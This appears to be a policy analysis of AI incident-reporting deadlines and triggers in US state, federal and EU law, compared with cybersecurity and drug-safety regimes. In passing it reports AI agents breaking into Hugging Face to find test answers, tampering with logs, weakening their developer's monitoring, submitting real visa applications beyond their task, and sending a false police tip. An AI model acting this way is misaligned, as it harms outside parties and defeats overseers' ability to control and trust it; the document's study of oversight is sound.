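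The CIRCIA deadlines will not bind anyone until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule, and it missed the October 2025 date that Congress had set. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines for AI may therefore take effect before the federal one for power companies and hospitals.

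The four data and cybersecurity laws require the organisation that suffered the incident to report it, while the AI laws require the company that built the model to do so. That company may be the last to learn of the harm. For example, Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were involved.

Drug trials are a closer match, because the duty falls on the trial's sponsor, usually the drug's maker, while the patients fall ill in clinics run by others. Because the sponsor may not see these illnesses itself, the regulation requires it to promptly review safety information from any source, including foreign regulators and unpublished papers. The EU Code of Practice has a similar duty to search media reports and incident databases. Under the GDPR, a contractor that handles personal data must instead tell its client about a breach without undue delay. SB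 53 binds only developers, so a hospital that runs a frontier model in its own software has no duty under the act to tell the developer when something goes wrong.

Several of the older rules also cover events that have not yet hurt anyone. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption or considerable damage. A drug sponsor must report animal tests that suggest a significant risk to humans. CIRCIA can cover a substantial loss of confidentiality, which would probably include the theft of a model's weights if the final rule applies to AI developers.

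### Documented and suspected borrowing

The European Commission says in the preamble to the DORA time limits that they should follow NIS2 as far as possible. This is the clearest written evidence of borrowing, and it concerns two of the older regimes.

The evidence for where the AI windows came from is weaker. Neither the bargaining over New York's 72 hours nor the California committee's comparison of the two windows explains the numbers. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 drew extensively on the expert report Governor Newsom had commissioned and left out SB 1047's 72-hour window. That explains much of SB 53's general approach, but not the choice of 15 days.

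CIRCIA is the most likely American model for the 72-hour window. The GDPR and NIS2 count from awareness, whereas CIRCIA counts from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. SB 1047 used the same number and nearly the same test two years later, and New York and Illinois followed. The only evidence for this link is the similar wording, and 72 hours was common enough in cybersecurity law by 2024 that a drafter could have chosen it without copying any one statute.

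The likeness is much closer for the EU's deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days. Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets the same three deadlines: two days for a serious threat to public health, ten for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and fifteen for other serious incidents. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly since the AI Act is partly a product-safety law. Borrowing from the medical rules would also help explain why the AI Act sets a shorter deadline for infrastructure incidents than for deaths. The medical rules' two-day deadline is for dangers that could spread to many people, and the AI Act's drafters seem to have applied it to infrastructure instead.

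California's 15-day deadline also matches the drug-trial rule, and both laws set a shorter deadline when lives are at risk, but these similarities are weak evidence that California copied the rule. California's 24-hour deadline was added to the bill later, so its two deadlines did not originate as a pair. The reasons for the longer deadline also differ. A drug sponsor has to judge whether the drug or the disease being treated made a patient ill, and one case may not be enough to tell.

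### Speed against accuracy

The NIS2 preamble describes two competing purposes for incident reporting. Quick reports help stop an incident from spreading and let the victim ask for help, while detailed reports let other organisations learn from it. A short window serves the first purpose, but the people writing the report are often also trying to contain the incident. Under NIS2, member states should make sure that reporting does not take staff away from that work. DORA limits the first notice to the most important facts for the same reason.

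In CIRCIA, Congress required companies to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and prohibited CISA from setting a shorter deadline.

The Hugging Face breach shows how a short deadline can lead to errors in a report. A report filed within 72 hours would probably have repeated OpenAI's first description of the more capable model as "pre-release", while one filed on the fifteenth day could have included the company's correction that it had never intended to release the model.

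But an official who learned of the breach within days, instead of at the end of the longer window, could have asked sooner which other organisations the agents had affected. Even 15 days would have been too short for a full account, because OpenAI's findings on log tampering came out more than a month after the breach.

The best reporting window depends on how quickly the harm can grow and who can stop it. A developer can shut down a model running on its own servers without waiting for the government, but it can't shut down a stolen copy, so warning possible victims becomes more urgent. A single deadline for both cases will be too long for thefts or needlessly short for incidents the developer can stop itself.

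### Reporting in stages

NIS2 sets several deadlines instead of one. The early warning only has to include enough to alert the authorities and let the company ask for help, including whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity, and the final report covers the likely cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

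Under this schedule, the Hugging Face breach would have required a warning by 21 July, a notification by 23 July and a final report by 23 August, counting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. OpenAI published its technical report three days after the last of these deadlines, so the schedule would not have required an explanation much sooner than the company was able to give one.

Among the AI regimes, only the EU Code of Practice has fully staged reporting, with regular updates and a final report. The 24-hour warning in the three state laws covers only imminent physical danger, so it is not a true first stage, and follow-up to the main report is optional.

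All five older regimes require companies to supply information missing from the first report later. Under the GDPR, a company that cannot supply everything at once must provide the rest without undue further delay. CIRCIA will require prompt updates whenever substantial new information appears, until the company tells CISA that it has resolved the incident. Drug sponsors must send relevant follow-up information as soon as they have it. New York set a window as short as CIRCIA's but did not require follow-up, so its officials may receive only a hurried first account.

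Each extra report in a staged system takes time to write. For a frontier developer, that time is small compared with the time spent on the investigation itself. It would matter more to a small company that released an open-weight model and has little information about what users did with it.

### Late, excessive and uninformative reports

Experience with the older rules suggests that companies and officials will argue about which event starts a deadline at least as much as about the number of days. Such disputes can arise even under a detailed text like DORA. Suppose a bank becomes aware of an incident at 09:00 on Monday.

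| When the bank classifies the incident as major | First notice due by |
| --- | --- |
| Monday, 13:00 | Monday, 17:00 |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | Wednesday, 14:00 |

The 24-hour limit sets the deadline in the second case. It has no effect in the third, because a firm that classifies an incident after the first 24 hours gets four hours from the classification. DORA at least makes clear how its two limits combine, which New York's law does not do for "determination" and "reasonable belief". Under both laws, a company may benefit from deciding slowly.

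The drafters of the DORA limits changed the events from which the deadlines run. Better Regulation's *Time limits for the initial notification and intermediate report and final reports* (2023) reproduces a draft with the same limits as the final text (4 hours, 24 hours, 72 hours and one month). In the draft, the 24 hours ran from detection of the incident, and the later reports were generally due a fixed time after its classification. The final text counts the 24 hours from awareness and each later report from the one before. For an AI developer, the gap between detection and awareness could be large, because monitoring software may flag an agent's behaviour days before anyone reads the alert.

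Drug regulators have not fully agreed on a starting event either. Under the current regulation, the 15 days start when the sponsor determines that a reaction qualifies. According to the FDA's *IND Application Reporting* page, they start on the day the sponsor first received the information, as they did under an older version of the regulation. If a sponsor takes ten days to make its determination, its report is due 25 days after it received the information under the current regulation, but 15 days after under the FDA page.

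For deaths and life-threatening reactions, the regulation avoids this problem by counting the seven days from first receipt. This makes the more urgent deadline easier to trigger than the less urgent one, while the reverse is true in New York and Illinois.

In a university thesis on the GDPR's breach rule, Aires (2025) argues that penalties lead some companies to hide breaches and others to report too much to protect themselves. Aires suggests that the two-tier model in NIS2 could work better. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Aires doesn't measure how many companies respond in either way.

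Fear of excessive reporting has also slowed CIRCIA. Companies told CISA that its proposed definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule would bind these companies, so they had reason to expect the worst. Four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the definition is still not settled, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the term "critical safety incident" could cause similar trouble in AI law.

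The risk of a flood of reports is a weaker objection to broad reporting by frontier developers, because there are so few such developers. CIRCIA will apply across critical infrastructure, but even if several AI companies each had as many losses of control as California attributes to OpenAI, the state would receive only a few hundred reports, which a small team could read. The harder filtering would happen inside the companies, where monitoring systems can produce far more alerts than staff can check.

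Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services. A 72-hour window does not shorten the time before a person first reports one of these incidents.

### Whether officials can act within hours

Older cybersecurity laws set deadlines for the government too. Under NIS2, the national response team or authority must answer an early warning without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on containing the incident. Under CIRCIA, CISA will have 24 hours to pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies. If a company fails to report, CISA can request the information directly and then subpoena it.

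California and New York set no such deadlines for their offices, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to shut down a model. The police or public health agency that receives a warning under the 24-hour rule has emergency powers, though it may know little about AI.

The EU's AI Office can order corrective measures, but it is less clear whether it can do so within hours. By early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had still not opened its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A formal investigation is slower than an emergency request, so this delay is only a rough guide to how fast the office could act.

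Even established agencies have staffing problems. In September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while it finished the CIRCIA rule, according to Geller (2026). New York's AI office announced its first full-time employee that same month. In California, Cal OES has hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and colleagues. *Trust but Verify* treats the sorting of incident reports as a design choice that the state still has to make.

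The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point about a proposed federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. Incident-reporting deadlines also depend on officials having the staff and tools to respond, but nothing visible happens when they are too slow.

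Warning others is often the most useful thing an agency can do in the first hours. In CISA's announcement of its new reporting form, Chris Butera, a senior official at the agency, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". To give a useful warning, officials need to know how the attack worked and what it targeted. The brief first reports that the three states require may not include those details.

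## What the deadlines show about where legislators expect risk

The event that starts a reporting deadline may show at which stage of a model's lifecycle legislators think danger arises. The length of the deadline may show how fast they think harm will spread, or how useful they think an early report will be.

The timing and length of a reporting deadline can both mislead about where legislators expect risk. A deadline may fall when information becomes available rather than when legislators expect danger. Tax returns, for example, are due after the end of the year because people know their income by then. A short window may reflect a fear of fast-moving harm, or only that the report is easy to write. Legislators also vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a law need not express one shared belief.

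The 24-hour warning is the most informative deadline about where legislators expect risk. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, connect California's version to emergency response because it lets the state act quickly. That is convincing, since the warning is due only when people are in imminent danger. The other deadlines are much less informative. New York allows the same 72 hours whether a model has killed 60 people or has deceived its developer without hurting anyone, so the deadline can't be an estimate of how fast each kind of harm spreads. The EU sets a shorter deadline for infrastructure than for deaths, a difference that probably came from its rules on medical devices.

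Starting events are better evidence, but people can read them in quite different ways.

### Harm after release

On the simplest reading, legislators expect harm mainly once people are using a model. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, as do three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident. California and New York both considered broader definitions and then narrowed them.

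The best support for this reading comes from the experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice around the time he vetoed SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat incident reporting as a way to monitor models after deployment. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that officials need to learn what happens as more people use the models. They recommend that reporting start with "a tightly defined set of harms".

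They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory incident reports if it tested its model well enough before release and published a summary. This assumes that testing reduces danger without causing any, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. Fortunately, SB 53 did not adopt the suggestion.

The focus on harm has continued since that summer. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that governments will want, for example, reports of models causing "serious harm within their borders," but they also wrote that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

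But a reporting duty triggered by harm can still apply before a model is released. If an agent escaped its developer's control and injured someone, SB 53 would require a report even if no customer had ever used the model.

Bommasani and colleagues also argue that policy should not wait for observed harm, and they want legislators to use predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well. They favor a narrow definition because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports among unimportant ones. They expect agencies to review the reports often and revise the criteria as they learn more. Their recommendation is a plan for collecting evidence and does not predict where harm will occur.

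A legislator who mainly fears a catastrophe with mass casualties could also see a single injury as an early warning, such as a broken wrist caused by an AI agent outside its developer's control. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says the incident reports are meant to let governments intervene before incidents escalate into catastrophes.

### Danger before release

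Some provisions strongly suggest that legislators also thought a model could be dangerous before its release. The clearest example is California's requirement for summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which would be unnecessary if models became dangerous only once customers had them.

The deception clause, which requires no harm, supports the same conclusion. Legislators weakened it in September 2025, but they neither deleted it nor added an injury requirement, although they added one for thefts of weights.

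Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider's risk tiers must include at least one for capabilities that its models have not yet reached. The provider must also estimate when it might develop models that exceed the highest tier its models have already reached, and carry out lighter evaluations at set points, which can be based on training compute or the stage of development. However, independent experts drafted the Code, so it is only indirect evidence of what the EU's legislators believed.

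The EU's early deadline for notice, two weeks, does not by itself show that legislators expect risk during training, because officials could want time to prepare for a release even if they thought training was safe.

China's rules also show that governments can have reasons other than fear of an early catastrophe to check a model before release, such as wanting to control what it writes. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment includes discrimination, reliability and whether a model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks.

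### Bargaining, borrowing and what officials can check

A sceptic can explain most of the deadlines without referring to legislators' beliefs about risk. The best evidence comes from California, where SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began and to build in a way to shut models down, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature passed SB 53 about a year after SB 1047. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not require developers to report most incidents until they cause harm.

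The veto and industry opposition explain the change better than a new view of the risk does. Legislators are unlikely to have come to see the period before release as safer, because models became more capable during that year. The committee analysis prepared for them also quotes a warning that acting on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities.

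OpenAI was among the companies lobbying in 2025. It had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI asked California to recognise federal and international rules, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that the aim was to "make the number of bills go down". That is a critic's guess about motive, but it shows that the final wording may have little to do with anyone's theory of risk.

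Borrowing probably accounts for many of the numbers, which legislators could adopt without estimating how quickly an AI incident would develop.

Deadlines also depend on what officials can check. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers choose the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers by considering when a quantity first becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The same considerations apply to choosing the event that starts a reporting deadline.

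| Starting event | When it can be known | How easy it is to establish | Who outside the company can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing a compute threshold | Before training, by estimate | Fairly easy | Operators of the computing facilities |
| Release | On the day | Easy | Anyone |
| Reaching a dangerous capability | After development, though forecasts are possible | Hard, because experts disagree about tests | Evaluators with access to the model |
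| Injury or damage | After the event | Harm is often clear, but the model's part in it may not be | Victims, hospitals and police |
| Deception of the developer | When someone examines the logs | Hard | Almost nobody |

Deadlines triggered by the events in the first two rows of the table are the easiest to enforce. Letting companies judge whether a requirement applies to them can make a law ineffective. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether they were covered, and many decided they were not.

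But the sceptical explanation doesn't account for the internal-use summaries or the deception clause. Officials can hardly verify either, no older law offered an obvious model, and industry had no reason to ask for them. Bargaining explains what opponents removed from a bill better than what supporters put in and refused to give up.

The sceptic is therefore mostly right about the length of the windows and the requirement for an injury. But the other provisions show that some legislators took danger inside the company seriously before the break-ins of 2026. The best evidence is in the wording of the duties and definitions. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which reveals more about what legislators feared than the choice of 15 days over 72 hours.

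### A stress test of reporting triggers

Legislators' choice of which events start a deadline determines which incidents officials hear about. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem against the laws as they stood in April 2026. They drew 27 features that a reporting rule might use from AI regulation, incident databases and older systems in fields such as public health and finance. They then reduced these to eight criteria and arranged them as a flowchart.

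The first questions in the flowchart are whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the scope of the rules. The next step is to check for three events that need an immediate response even if nobody has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; exfiltration of a model's weights; and loss of control by the developer. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

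For each of ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the flowchart would have raised an alarm, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

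| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| State-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
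| Police disrupt an alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI | Escalate |
| A network of websites plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

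The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well for harm that builds up gradually. The psychological harm and the Grok images reached "escalate" only because the criteria allowed many small cases to be counted together.

Gomez and colleagues also found that, in most cases, the EU AI Act and SB 53 require confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. They identify the deception clause as the only working trigger in the two laws that doesn't require confirmed harm, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. They misquote SB 53 as making a theft of weights reportable if it results in property damage. The law is therefore narrower than they describe, and their criticism is, if anything, too mild.

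They argue that officials should hear of an event before harm occurs when three conditions hold together:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- No single organisation can see both the dangerous event and the harm that follows.

Their model is the World Health Organization's rule for diseases such as smallpox. A country must report even a single case, because the reports are meant to help prevent an outbreak.

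A theft of weights clearly meets the last condition, because the developer sees only the theft, while the victims see only the damage. Time is also short because nobody can recall a stolen file. Whether severe harm is likely depends on the thief and the model. An employee who takes a copy to a rival company is less dangerous than a criminal gang, but the developer may not know who the thief is, which is a good reason to report at once.

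The conditions fit the Hugging Face breach less well. OpenAI and Hugging Face each saw only part of it, and it unfolded within days, but the agents were looking for test answers, and severe, irreversible harm was not clearly likely. The flowchart would still escalate the breach immediately as a loss of control, so the list of immediate triggers covers more than the argument for it supports. A second justification would help, such as the value of learning from failures that turn out to be harmless.

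The study has other limits. Ten incidents are a small sample, and different assessors could reach different results, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. None of the ten was a theft of weights, so their case for reporting such thefts early depends on reasoning and comparisons with other fields. They also tested their own flowchart for deciding when countries should coordinate, but a state office can reasonably want to hear about incidents that need no international response. In the EU, their finding about confirmed harm applies only to the AI Act itself, not to the Code of Practice, which covers thefts of weights that have hurt nobody.

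### The case for waiting for harm

When an injury triggers the duty to report, staff have something definite to look for and don't have to judge how much a strange event has increased the chance of a future disaster. Officials receive fewer reports, and each is more likely to matter. A company that has no harmful incidents has no reports to write, which Bommasani and colleagues list among the benefits of incident reporting.

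Reports can also be expensive for governments to process. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits would probably be much larger.

A broader duty may also fail to produce honest reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best when companies and officials share an interest in fixing the problem. A company will often have to explain an injury anyway, but it can easily keep quiet about a near miss that nobody outside the company noticed.

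Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that a candid report can show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. That information helps prevent the next incident, but it also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. A duty to report near misses would make this problem worse by creating a record of failures that had not yet hurt anyone. Bommasani and colleagues mention a safe harbour as one remedy, under which people who report incidents avoid some penalties. American aviation regulators already offer limited immunity to encourage voluntary reports.

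These are good arguments against a duty to report everything unusual, but much weaker ones against a duty to report a short list of specific events. A rule is clear when the company can tell whether the event has happened, and the event does not always have to involve harm for the company to tell. Requiring an injury before stolen model weights must be reported makes the duty less clear, because the developer can confirm the theft from its own records but may never hear of the injury.

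The argument for clarity is stronger for loss of control, because the phrase could cover both an agent that ignores one instruction and an agent that breaks into another company's servers. A legislature could avoid this problem by naming the event, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission. Deception is even harder to define, so it is odd that this category, the vaguest in California's law, is the only one that doesn't require harm.

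Gomez and colleagues also argue that developers are usually the only ones who can see a dangerous event before it causes harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. In their view, requiring developers to report a few early events would give officials information they are unlikely to get any other way.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California start with a narrow definition and widen it later. They suggested that legislators consider letting agencies expand the criteria, and noted that the state had amended its data-breach law several times as new threats appeared. SB 53 starts with a narrow definition but does not let Cal OES widen it, so any change needs a new law.

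### Proposals since the break-ins

Some federal legislators wanted earlier reports even before the attack on Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. A company's discovery about its own model would trigger the report, as in the incident category that California dropped from SB 53 in 2025.

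OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, a month after disclosing its part in the break-in. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

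This definition would remove the need for an injury, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. Of the four cases from 2026, it would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the one at the Medicare portal, if the agent reached confidential data. It would probably not cover the German wiki case, because the agents stole nothing, or the case in which agents weakened OpenAI's own monitoring, because no third party was involved.

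The same limit excludes the most useful early warning, the compromise of an internal service that OpenAI found on 5 July. The compromise involved only OpenAI's own systems, so a reporting duty based on OpenAI's wording would not have started until later.

Neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, mentions a proposed reporting window. Monitoring could still lead to earlier reports by helping companies discover incidents sooner. In the July case, recognizing the warning signs sooner would have mattered more than a shorter window.

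Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and reports that Darren Kimura, a technology executive, thinks competitors may struggle to afford such safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its new controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The proposal may give OpenAI an advantage over competitors, but few small rivals train models large enough for SB 53 to cover. The proposal could also be good even if it serves OpenAI's interests. A better criticism is that it leaves out failures inside the company.

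The federal government went further on that point in October, though only in voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer, three agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the controls its operator uses to limit its task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if it occurs mainly because an attacker has given the agent malicious instructions. The compromise of 5 July would probably qualify.

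The guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for sharing them with the agencies. In Hoefer's main example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which was processed. SB 53 would not require a report of this, because there was no injury or apparent deception, but the event closely matches the federal definition.

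The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, also said that developers must disclose incidents "immediately". That requirement means little unless it specifies which event starts the clock, even though it sounds stricter than 72 hours. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, soon after detection, but the police counted from the tip itself and complained of a delay of roughly two months.

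Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a more precise deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. This requirement would cover only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

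No harm would have to occur for this deadline to start, and an outsider would make the report. But the 72 hours would run from the end of the assessment. If an evaluator found the risk on 1 March and finished the assessment on 31 March, the report would be due on 3 April. The window should start when the evaluator finds the risk, because a month is too long to wait for a warning of imminent catastrophe.

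The draft drew more criticism for its limits on the government's power to block models. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

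*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals now in Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

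Of the three, the SAFE AI Act makes the clearest move to an earlier stage. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both kinds of deployment. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Her complaint is much better evidence of where a legislator expects risk than any deadline, though it shows only what she thought after the break-ins.

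Testing before internal use would not by itself change when incident reports are due. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise mandatory incident reporting, but their announcement doesn't specify what event would start the deadline or how many days it would allow. Hashim and colleagues mention no incident-reporting deadline in any of the three bills. If the final text copied California's definition of a reportable incident, the government could test a model before staff used it and still not be told when that model broke into another company's systems.

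Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the states could keep their own deadlines or make them run from earlier events.
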